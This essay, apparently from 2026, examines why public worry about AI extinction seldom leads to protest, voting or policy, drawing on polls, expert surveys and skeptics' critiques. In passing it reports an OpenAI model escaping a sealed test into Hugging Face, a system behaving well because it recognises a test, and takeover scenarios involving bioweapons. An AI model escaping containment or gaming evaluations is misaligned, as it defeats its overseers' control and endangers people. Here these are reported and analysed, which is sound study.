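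### Marches and signatures

Few people have protested about AI, though the number is growing. Joseph Miller, director of the campaign group PauseAI UK, said that its first protest in 2023 consisted of him and one other person (Foot, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, 2026). On February 28, 2026, about 300 people marched through King's Cross in London (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). PauseAI (2026) called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI. In March 2026, nearly 200 people marched in San Francisco (Tech Newsday, *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause*, 2026).

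September's warnings had a mixed effect. Tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days, according to Foot. But on September 17, while the story was still widely covered, only about two dozen protesters gathered outside a technology conference in San Francisco (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). Turnout was higher in November. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic when its shares began trading (IBTimes UK, 2026, *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*), and about 1,000 came to a PauseAI rally on November 21 (Mills, 2026, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*). So SmarterArticles concluded too early, in October, that "nothing happened".

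Even these headcounts overstate how many people march because of extinction risk. At the February march, the head of PauseAI's global organization listed safety, labor, democracy and art among the crowd's concerns (Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*). The hundreds who marched to Downing Street on December 5 were also protesting data centers' energy use.

Comparing a march with a national poll exaggerates the gap, because most worried people live nowhere near the march. If San Franciscans resemble voters nationally, about 27% of the city's adults, or 190,000 people, think extinction from AI is likely. The 200 people who marched in March would be about one in a thousand of them. That is still very few, and fear of extinction has drawn much larger protests before. In June 1982, up to a million people gathered in New York's Central Park to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons,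 but that protest followed decades of anti-nuclear organizing, while AI protesters have had three years.

*One year of PauseAI UK* describes a scenario in which protests double in size every seven months until a million people march on Westminster. Starting from 300 people in February 2026, protests would reach that size at the end of 2032. Growth since February 2026 has been a little faster, but it would still be too slow if Coxon is right that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

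Petitions take less effort than other kinds of action and attract more people. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public accepts it, collected more than 71,000 signatures. Ekō's *The Human Statement*, which makes a much broader demand that AI stay under human control, has 340,000 signatures toward a goal of one million. Signing online takes about a minute, so fatalism or a low sense of efficacy must be keeping some people from signing, unless they never saw the petition, which is probably the more common reason.

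### A good reason to stay at home

Suppose someone believes that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade, and that a campaign with a million active members would lower it to 9%. Taking part costs them a Saturday, which they value at $100. If they value their own life at $10 million, the figure US agencies use, the whole campaign is worth $100,000 to them. But their share of its effect is only a millionth:

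0.01 × (1 / 1,000,000) × $10,000,000 = $0.10

A person who marches gives up $100 for ten cents. If the others march, this person gets nearly all the benefit anyway, and if the others don't, one marcher won't help. Yet if all one million people reason this way, each saves $100 and loses $100,000. The economist Mancur Olson made this argument about large groups in general in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

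More fear would hardly change the answer. If the same person put the risk at 50%, and the campaign could still remove a tenth of it, their Saturday would be worth 50 cents. The size of the movement matters much more. If 1,000 members, roughly the number at November's rally, could lower the risk by one percentage point, each member's share would be worth $100, just enough to cover the cost. But it is hard to believe that so few marchers could have that large an effect.

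The calculation also changes for someone who cares about other people. Lowering the risk by one in 100 million would save an expected 80 lives out of 8 billion, at $1.25 each, which would make the march one of the best ways to spend a Saturday. Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan similarly argued in *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007) that a tiny chance of deciding an election can be worth taking for the sake of everybody else. So free-riding is rational for a selfish person who puts the risk at 10%, but hard to justify for an altruistic one who thinks the campaign would work. Few people think in terms of expected lives, though, and someone numb to large numbers might not be moved by 80 of them.

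Experimental evidence suggests that people free-ride on protests. In *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), Davide Cantoni, David Yang, Noam Yuchtman and Jane Zhang found that students were less likely to join a pro-democracy march in Hong Kong after learning that more of their fellow students planned to go than they had thought. But that march was part of an established movement. If a protest were expected to draw only two dozen people, news of a larger crowd might instead encourage others to join by reassuring them that they wouldn't look foolish.

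Benjamin Schmidt, a German activist with PauseAI, thought as a computer science student that a superintelligent machine was at least 50 years away, that nobody would be foolish enough to build one they couldn't control, and that if somebody did, other people would deal with it (Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI*). He changed his mind when he saw how fast AI was progressing and how few other people seemed interested, and he has since given up his doctorate to campaign. Someone who has been relying on others to do the work has more reason to start once he discovers that nobody else is doing it.

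AI companies face the same problem on a larger scale, in the form of a prisoner's dilemma. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). To resolve the dilemma, the group Stop the AI Race demands that the head of every major laboratory promise to pause if every other major laboratory credibly does the same. The novelist Robin Sloan, who took part in the group's July march, would have stayed away from a march against AI in general but admired this demand (Sloan, 2026, *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*). A company that makes the promise gives up nothing unless its rivals stop too, so fear of falling behind is no reason to refuse. The difficulty is then making the pause credible, since somebody has to check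 that the others have really stopped.

### Do people think anyone can slow AI down?

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, 64% said it was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). According to SmarterArticles, 48% in a Politico poll that month said AI was already good enough and development should pause, while 31% wanted development to continue.

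It is much less clear whether people think a slowdown is *possible*, because pollsters rarely ask. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* says the public sees AI's expansion as "all but inevitable", but the Ipsos poll it cites was about products and services that use AI. A person can expect AI in every phone and still think governments could prohibit superintelligence. The closest measure of fatalism may be an October 2025 YouGov survey, also reported by SmarterArticles, in which 63% of Americans thought AI was likely to become too advanced for humans to control. But an outcome can be likely and still preventable, and some of these people may expect humans to lose control because they think nobody will try hard enough to keep it.

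Distrust of government is better documented. Two-thirds of Americans told CBS News in May 2026 that government policy probably or certainly would not make sure AI was used appropriately. Asked which party would handle AI better, 39% of respondents in the AP-NORC poll said they trusted neither, a larger share than chose either party. Yet 65% told the Annenberg Public Policy Center early that year that the government had done too little to regulate AI. People who want regulation but don't expect it to work have low response efficacy. They are not fatalists in the strict sense, and seeing a single law work might change their minds.

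This distrust can't explain much of the change in concern over time, because it has barely changed. The share of voters confident that the federal government could regulate AI properly was 39% in 2023 and 36% in 2026, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Distrust could still explain why worry so rarely turns into action. A voter who believes AI is dangerous but expects Congress to regulate it badly has good reason to vote on other issues, such as grocery prices.

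Another reason to give up, which politicians often use, is that China won't stop if America does. Voters don't seem to find it decisive. In a Fox News poll, eight in ten favored a careful approach to AI, while two in ten preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found that most chose stricter rules when they had to pick between those and keeping America's lead. Pew Research Center (2026) asked which country was ahead and how much American leadership mattered.

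None of these questions measures whether people think China would carry on regardless. Someone could be willing to lose the race and still believe that the winner will kill everybody. But even if China did carry on, an American pause could still lower the risk. If American and Chinese laboratories each account for half of a 10% risk, an American pause would lower it to 5%, provided the pause didn't increase the risk from China. The pause would be pointless only if Chinese laboratories alone would produce the full 10%, and they have been some months behind the Americans.

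### Fatalism about the climate

Climate researchers have studied fatalism for longer. In Eurobarometer surveys in 2008 and 2009, about three in ten Europeans agreed that climate change was unstoppable and nothing could be done about it. In American surveys by Yale and George Mason universities, fewer than one in five have said it is already too late to act. But the wording makes a big difference. *Climate anxiety in children and young people* (Hickman et al., 2021) surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, and 56% agreed that "humanity is doomed". Most young people seem unlikely to believe this literally, and some were probably expressing despair or anger at governments.

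In *Unstoppable climate change?* (2019), Adam Mayer and E. Keith Smith analyzed survey data from many countries and found that people with fatalistic beliefs were less likely to report changing their behavior and less willing to pay to address climate change. This fits the idea that fatalism discourages action, but unwillingness to pay may also contribute to fatalism, because people who don't want to pay have a motive to decide that paying is useless. And if fatalists are a minority, fatalism can't explain why everyone else fails to act.

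Pessimism doesn't always discourage people, either. For *How Hope and Doubt Affect Climate Change Mobilization* (2019), Jennifer Marlon and colleagues asked Americans what made them hopeful or doubtful about dealing with global warming. Those who doubted that humans could affect the climate were less politically engaged and less supportive of climate policies. But people who worried that others weren't doing enough were more engaged, and so were those whose hope came from seeing others act. People who hoped that God or nature would take care of the problem were less engaged. These are also correlations, but they suggest that campaigners needn't choose between hope and gloom, because a person can think things are going badly and still think effort matters.

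Some of the pessimism about other people is wrong. In *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (2024), Peter Andre and colleagues surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. Sixty-nine percent said they would give 1% of their income every month to fight global warming, but on average people guessed that only 43% of their compatriots would. Saying yes to a pollster is much easier than paying. Still, people who would do their part if others did may hold back because they underestimate how willing others are, and correcting that mistake takes less effort than frightening them. Nobody seems to have run a comparable survey on what Americans think other Americans would do about AI.

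### Death with dignity

Some people accept the warnings about AI so completely that they see little hope. On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky announced in a blog post that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, had adopted a "Death with Dignity" strategy. He wrote that people were not going to solve the problem of controlling advanced AI, so they should aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. Readers could treat the post as an April Fools' joke, but Yudkowsky's pessimism was genuine.

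The post is less fatalistic than its title. Yudkowsky measured dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, so that anyone who doubles the odds earns one point:

dignity gained = log₂(odds after ÷ odds before)

Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% earns about one point, as does raising it from 50% to 67%, because each roughly doubles the odds. The first gain is worth 8 million expected lives and the second about 1.3 billion. Because the scale is logarithmic, people who think the situation is nearly hopeless can still feel that they are making progress. The points come from actually improving the odds, so somebody who followed the advice would do much the same work as an optimist. A true fatalist, who thinks effort can't change the odds at all, would expect to earn no points whatever they did.

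Yudkowsky also argued that people who refuse to accept that they will probably lose tend, out of desperation, to base their plans on convenient assumptions about the world or talk themselves into drastic and unethical acts. Someone working for dignity has less reason to do either.

Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI security, replied a few days later in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. In card games, "outs" are the cards that could still win the game for a losing player, who plays as though one of them will come. Ladish thought this approach would lead people to do much the same things as Yudkowsky's advice, but would motivate them better because they would still be trying to win. Paul Christiano disagreed with the forecast. That June, he responded to a longer list of Yudkowsky's reasons for despair, and he accepted many of them but thought Yudkowsky was far more confident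 than his arguments justified.

The objections to the mood and to the forecast both seem right, but neither bears much on whether despair makes people passive. Yudkowsky went on to write a 2023 article in *Time* calling for a worldwide shutdown of advanced AI development and a 2025 book, with Nate Soares, arguing for an international ban. He has done more about the danger than almost anybody who puts the risk at 10%. But someone whose career is warning about AI is an unusual case, and any readers who quietly gave up after being persuaded by his pessimism wouldn't have written about it.

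There is fatalism inside the laboratories too. In an appeal quoted by Forlini, Coxon asked researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway". A researcher who says this may well be right that someone else would take the job, but the belief is also very convenient for someone with a large salary.

### Is it too frightening to think about?

Perhaps people avoid the subject because it reminds them of death. Terror management theory, which the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon proposed in 1986, is about how people cope with wanting to live while knowing they will die. According to the theory, people reminded of death first push the thought away, for example by telling themselves that they are healthy. Once they are no longer consciously thinking about death, they protect themselves less directly, by clinging to their country,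 religion or morals, which will outlast them. If the theory is right, someone told that AI may kill everyone might dismiss the warning, or become more patriotic and demand that America win the AI race.

In an early experiment, 22 municipal court judges in Arizona set bail for a woman accused of prostitution. Judges who had first answered questions about their own death set it at $455 on average, compared with $50 for the others, apparently because they were defending their moral values. A 2010 review by Brian Burke, Andy Martens and Erik Faucher covered 277 experiments of this kind and found a fairly large effect on average.

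Terror management theory then failed its most careful test. In *Many Labs 4* (2022), Richard Klein and colleagues repeated one of its classic experiments with more than 1,500 participants at laboratories across the United States. People wrote about either their own death or watching television, then rated one essay that praised America and another that criticized it. Writing about death didn't noticeably increase their preference for the favorable essay, whether or not the original researchers had advised the laboratory. Defenders replied that an effect did appear among laboratories that had taken the advice and recruited as many people as planned, but those laboratories supplied only a small part of the data. The many earlier successes are also weaker evidence than they look, because journals tend to publish experiments that work. The theory is therefore a poor basis for claims about how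 people respond to AI.

Avoidance doesn't depend on that theory, though. People with a parent who has Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder, have a 50% chance of inheriting it, and a genetic test can show whether they have. In *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (2013), Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey found that fewer than 10% of the at-risk people they followed took the test before they had symptoms. Those who hadn't been tested made decisions about retirement and children much as if they didn't have the disease. There is no cure, so a bad result would bring a lot of fear and only limited help. If that is why people refuse the test, the public might be more willing to think about AI risk once they had something useful to do about it.

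Polls can't easily measure how many people are avoiding the subject of AI in this way, because someone who avoids it successfully would tell a pollster they weren't scared. But the public's behavior in September doesn't look much like avoidance. Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days. Many of those were repeat or passing views, but people who couldn't bear the subject are unlikely to have spread it so widely.

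## Could the muted response be reasonable doubt?

Someone who has heard the warnings and found them unconvincing may not be making a mistake, and some of the people who argue this know a lot about AI. Explaining the muted response by numbness, films, distance or fatalism assumes that people should worry more than they do.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform the economy. Better methods have to become useful products, and organizations then have to rearrange their work around those products. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, so people would have time to notice failures and correct them. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that an AI would pursue a badly worded goal until everyone was dead. A system that took its instructions so literally would botch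 minor jobs, so nobody would give it an important one.

This is reassuring only if failures show up early and people hand over control slowly. A system that behaved well because it recognized a test would do the minor jobs perfectly. And AI companies adopt their own products very fast. In *Yes, you should panic about AI* (2026), the historian Rutger Bregman cites an investigation by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speedup. Hospitals and power companies may well adopt AI more slowly, but most extinction scenarios start inside an AI company.

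### How much do experts disagree?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who puts it at effectively zero. If people who understand the technology disagree this much, a layperson might reasonably wait until they come closer to agreeing.

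Most researchers are somewhere in between. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 of them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 1,321 estimated the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5%. The mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high answers.

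The wording made a large difference. Other participants estimated the chance of the same outcome occurring because people couldn't control advanced AI. Their median was higher, at 10%, even though a disaster can't be more likely to happen in one particular way than to happen at all. The answers about timing were even odder. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports an even chance that machines will outperform humans at every possible task by 2047. It reports the same chance that AI will be able to automate every occupation, which sounds like much the same thing, only by 2116.

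Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that asking researchers about extinction promotes the idea. Worried researchers may also be more eager to answer. Sandkühler and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates, which slightly eases this concern, but worried people within each group could still have been more likely to reply. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the surveys' leader argues that misunderstandings have made the method look less robust than it is.

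AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 with 1,580 researchers, mostly academics. The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. In 2023 that share ranged from 38% to 51% depending on the question, so opinion may not have moved much.

In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term political and economic questions, were less worried than AI specialists. Some researchers at AI companies are much more worried than either group. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind describing his own estimate as "ridiculously high".

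| Who | When | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI specialists in the same tournament | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median 3% |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5% |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | The same, through loss of control | Median 10% |
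| AI researchers | 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Over half said at least 10% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | Extinction within ten years | Above 10% |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | September 2026 | Extinction, with no date | At least 10% |

The researchers' figures include permanent disempowerment, which people could survive, so they aren't strictly estimates of extinction. Researchers who disagree about the probability can also agree about what to do. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

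Field surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and found two clusters of beliefs. In one, AI is a tool that people can control, and in the other it is an agent that they may be unable to control. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The least concerned participants were the least familiar with the ideas behind the warnings. Sixty-three percent of all participants knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to acquire resources and prevent people from switching it off.

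Field concludes that people who work on AI safety should explain their concepts better. But few people read up on a subject they find far-fetched, so unfamiliarity may result from doubt as much as cause it. The survey is also small, only a tenth of the people Field emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship.

Even long discussion doesn't seem to bring the two sides to agreement. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues had 11 skeptics and 11 worried participants spend weeks considering each other's arguments. The skeptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. So neither side had simply overlooked something that the other could point out.

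A layperson who can't tell which side is right still shouldn't settle near zero. Suppose she gives the skeptics 90% of the weight and the worried group 10%:

0.9 × 0.12% + 0.1 × 20% ≈ 2.1%

Almost all of that comes from the group she mostly distrusts. Even if the skeptics said zero, she would have to give the worried group less than half a percent of the weight to get below 0.1%. But averaging lets anyone raise the result by naming a big enough number, so each group's weight should depend on how good its reasons are.

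But a 2% chance by the end of the century might not change her vote. That is about 0.03% a year, a little over twice an American's chance of dying in a road accident, and hardly anyone votes based on road safety. Voters can reasonably rank an issue low, though, when someone is already dealing with it, as governments do with road safety by requiring driving tests, seat belts and crash-tested cars.

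### Where do the numbers come from?

Some critics object to any estimate. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball complains that nobody asked how Hubinger arrived at his 10%, which seems "plucked out of thin air". The psychologist Steven Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points" (quoted in Robbins, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, 2026).

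Narayanan and Kapoor made the same objection more carefully in a 2024 essay. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of past fires, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. Extinction from AI has no past cases and no accepted theory, which leaves only the forecaster's judgement, and nobody can check whether that judgement is reliable. The estimates of Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, show how imprecise these figures are. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes him suggesting 10% over 20 years, and also saying in April 2024 that he thought the risk was more than 50%.

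All this is a good reason not to treat 10% as a measurement. But it counts just as much against LeCun's zero, since someone who says nobody knows the probability can't also be sure it is negligible. If the numbers are this uncertain, it makes sense to look for policies worth having across a wide range of them, such as outside testing of new models.

### How would it happen?

In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) accepts that machines will presumably become superintelligent eventually. He doesn't think they are trying to take over, now or any time soon. Even if they were, he argues, they would have to kill every person, and he has never seen a convincing explanation of how they would do it. He thinks the people who predict extinction underestimate humanity and know nothing about how wars work.

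Detailed accounts of an AI catastrophe tend to sound like fiction. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes the ending of "AI 2027", which Scott Alexander co-wrote. In that ending, an AI infects almost everyone with a dozen biological weapons, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors in bunkers and submarines. In an earlier exchange, *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), Pinker called most scenarios of this kind "preposterous".

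Bensinger and colleagues, who include Yudkowsky, argue more generally that nothing makes AI progress stop at the human level. They think a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, that today's methods would very likely give it the wrong ones, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal. People who argue this way often add that a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess champion without knowing which moves will do it. The comparison explains why they don't need to specify how a superintelligence would win, but we are sure about the chess champion because champions have beaten beginners many times, and we have no such record for superintelligence.

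Marcus's objection is strongest against scenarios in which literally everyone dies. An engineered pandemic that left a few million survivors would still be the worst disaster in history. Humans could also lose control permanently without a war. A reader who agrees with Marcus should therefore lower their estimate of extinction risk a lot, but their estimate of catastrophic AI risk much less.

When CNN asked Jacob Coxon how AI might kill everyone, he pointed to a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from a sealed test and got into the data platform Hugging Face. Ball was unimpressed, citing the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who noted that OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Ball adds that the operators could have turned the model off at any time, "had they been paying attention". That condition is important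 because people who fear losing control of AI expect its operators to be careless. In Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, security experts argue that the incidents so far call for tighter oversight rather than panic.

### Do the warnings sell AI?

Coxon insisted that the fear inside AI companies was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, replies that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising, because investors will pay more for a very powerful technology, and an AI that could end civilization could presumably also do routine office work. Marcus believes a decade of such talk has mainly made the AI companies richer and more powerful. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate, so the public assumes the people who build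 AI must know best.

These critics' arguments don't depend on the warnings being insincere, and Ball says Coxon and Hubinger were acting in good faith. The cruder theory, that the companies invented the danger to raise their share prices, is hard to believe. Alexander points out that most of the researchers in the 2024 survey had no company affiliation. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of "AI 2027", refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions too. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was discussing the risk in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed.

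These facts are good evidence that the people warning about AI are sincere, but much weaker evidence that they are right. Amodei's history suggests that some of them joined the industry because they already feared AI, in which case their agreement doesn't come from what they saw there. People offering reassurance have interests too. LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion, as Alexander notes, and Jensen Huang, who called the fear of extinction science fiction, sells AI chips.

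A motive to exaggerate makes a warning less informative without making the danger less likely. If AI companies would talk about extinction whether or not it was a real possibility, listeners should ignore their warnings and go by the other evidence, including warnings from academics and from the people who resigned.

### Failed prophecies and good forecasts

Older Americans have heard many predictions of disaster. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) said that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and they didn't. In an essay for his investment firm, a16z, Marc Andreessen argued that every important new technology, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic.

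Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered this argument before Canadian members of parliament (transcript on openparliament.ca). He agreed that many people who warned about past technologies were wrong, but said that the danger from nuclear weapons turned out to be real, and that governments treat them very differently from the internet. Failed predictions of extinction are also weaker evidence than they look, because nobody would survive to record a correct one. That reasoning doesn't apply to failed predictions of famine, which do suggest that clever people often raise false alarms.

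Bregman thinks the people warning about AI have the better track record. The engineer Dan Luu checked 26 predictions by the AI critic Ed Zitron and found all but one wrong. Kokotajlo correctly forecast in 2021 that within five years AI agents would use the web and complete tasks by themselves, and that chatbots would have hundreds of millions of regular users. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Alexander lists doubts about AI progress that Pinker expressed in 2019, 2022 and 2023, citing weaknesses that newer models later overcame.

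Bregman has picked an unusually bad skeptic and an unusually good forecaster. Most of the predictions he discusses are also about what AI can do or how many people will use it, and warnings about harm have been less accurate. In 2019 OpenAI held back its full GPT-2 model for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later after seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

The 2022 forecasting tournament is a fairer test because it included many people on both sides. Participants generally underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6%, but it succeeded. However, the organizers found no clear link between participants' short-term accuracy and their long-term fears.

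So the record is good evidence that AI will soon be far more capable, but much weaker evidence that it will kill everyone. It still counts against skeptics whose doubts were about capability. Pinker also argues that any intelligent system needs knowledge it can get only by observation and experiment. That argument is harder to dismiss, since even a superintelligence might have to wait for laboratory results.

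### Should people who expect to worry later worry now?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith noticed that each new advance made AI risk feel more real to him, although he had studied it for years and could have seen the advances coming. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), he argued that people who expect to be more worried later should be more worried now. This follows from probability theory, in which a person's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates they might have later, weighted by how likely each one is.

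Take someone who sees a 60% chance that AI will surpass people at almost everything by 2035. He knows that if it did, he would put the risk of extinction at 20%, and otherwise he would put it at zero. His estimate today should then be:

0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 0% = 12%

Someone who puts the risk at 1% but sees more than a 4% chance of ever raising that estimate to 25% is contradicting himself. Today's estimate should equal the average of the estimates he might hold later, and that chance alone would push the average above 1%. The rule works in the other direction too, so a person who expects to find the scare embarrassing in ten years should be less worried now.

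Carlsmith's argument assumes that the future worry will be a reasonable response to evidence. A person who would panic only because of a month of frightening headlines has no reason to panic in advance. The argument also concerns the probabilities people assign, not how they rank issues. A voter could expect AI to be her top issue in 2030 and rank it fifth today without contradiction, as long as whatever needs doing can wait until then.

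### What doubters said in 2023

The public's reasons for doubt may differ from the critics'. In 2023 Rethink Priorities asked Americans whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. In its first survey, 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. In a second, 31% disagreed, and Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* groups their explanations by theme.

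Of those who disagreed, 36% said other problems mattered more, often naming climate change. Another 23% said AI wouldn't cause extinction, 22% said it wasn't a threat yet, and 9% said people would control it. Only 3% mentioned science fiction. One person remembered writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later". None of the themes was about companies' motives or disagreement among experts, though those reasons may have become more common since September 2026.

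People who volunteered that AI wouldn't cause extinction therefore made up about 7% of everyone in the second survey. Others may have thought so without mentioning it, and the statement's mention of pandemics and nuclear war encouraged comparisons. But outright disbelief wasn't the main reason people gave, even among those who disagreed with the statement.

The "not yet" answers are less convincing now than when they were given. One respondent felt that dangerous AI couldn't be close because Siri still got dictated text messages wrong. Bregman notes that OpenAI has since published solutions to hundreds of open problems in mathematics. Rethink Priorities was struck by how many people assumed they needn't worry now about a danger AI didn't yet pose. That would be sensible if countermeasures could be ready quickly, but hardly anyone explained why they would be.

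### Telling doubt from bias

In *The Argument*'s poll, people who think extinction is likely ranked AI hardly any higher than everyone else did. If doubt were what keeps AI low on people's lists, this group should have ranked it much higher.

Some people who call extinction likely may not really believe it. They may have said "likely" because they dislike AI companies, or because it was the first answer that came to mind. One check would be whether they behave like people who expect to die soon, for instance by saving less for retirement. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish pointed out that if investors expected extinction soon, they would save less and long-term interest rates would rise. Rates at the time were too low to suggest that investors expected this. That evidence is about investors in 2023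 rather than voters in 2026, but a pollster could easily ask people who call extinction likely whether they are still paying into a pension.

Coleman and colleagues found that the median American would make preventing extinction the top priority only if the chance of it reached 30%. Doubts about whether AI is dangerous can't explain this answer, because the question asked people to imagine the probability. Either people care about extinction less than the death toll would suggest, or they feel a stronger duty to people who are suffering now.

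Doubt is a better explanation for the 73% of voters who didn't call extinction likely, and many of them may be right. But doubt about extinction would justify only part of AI's low rank, because the 6% who put AI in their top two issues were ranking everything about AI, including jobs, fraud and fake videos. Ball wants urgent legislation on several of those harms, and Robbins notes that Pinker and Alexander both think AI is dangerous and needs regulation. A voter who agreed with the skeptics about extinction would still have reasons to rank AI higher than most voters do.

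## How do politicians and officials respond, and why?

Voters can reasonably leave AI risk to the government if the government is dealing with it, but most American voters doubt that it is. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reports an October poll in which most respondents said the Trump administration and Congress were taking the risks too lightly. Politicians may be as unmoved by large numbers, or as wary of science fiction, as anyone else. But they also have to win elections, deal with lobbyists and worry about foreign rivals, and those pressures would remain even if every politician were frightened of AI.

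### What officials tell researchers

Few researchers have asked officials about AI, and even fewer have asked them about catastrophe. Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed 524 local US officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023 for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025). The researchers knew of only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on AI, which covered technologies such as self-driving cars and robotic surgery. The officials expected AI to increase surveillance, misinformation and political polarization, and many felt too uninformed to make decisions about it. Between the two surveys, support for regulation among Republican officials rose to a majority.

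British MPs felt similarly unprepared. In Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), which YouGov conducted, 44% were optimistic about AI but only 23% felt they understood what it would mean for citizens and society. The survey sampled 108 MPs, about a sixth of the House of Commons, according to Information Age's *Just 6% of MPs confident in UK regulators to monitor AI*.

Few congressional staff expect Congress to pass a federal framework for AI soon. In an April 2026 survey for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 11% thought one was likely to pass before the current Congress ended, compared with 48% for the Farm Bill and 43% for protections for children online. They may have expected disagreement about what to pass. In another survey, 57% of aides wanted a mixture of state and federal rules instead of a single set of federal rules, according to the Institute for Family Studies'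 *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026).

The best evidence on how officials view catastrophic AI risk comes from a survey of national security specialists. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 American specialists between April 30 and July 15, 2026, 87% of whom worked or had worked for the US government. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%. About a quarter saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. But most put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%.

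So these specialists are much more worried about losing control of AI than about extinction. Those views are consistent if someone imagines a system that escapes, does some damage and gets caught. Something like this happened during the survey's last week, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, but OpenAI didn't disclose it until six days after the survey closed.

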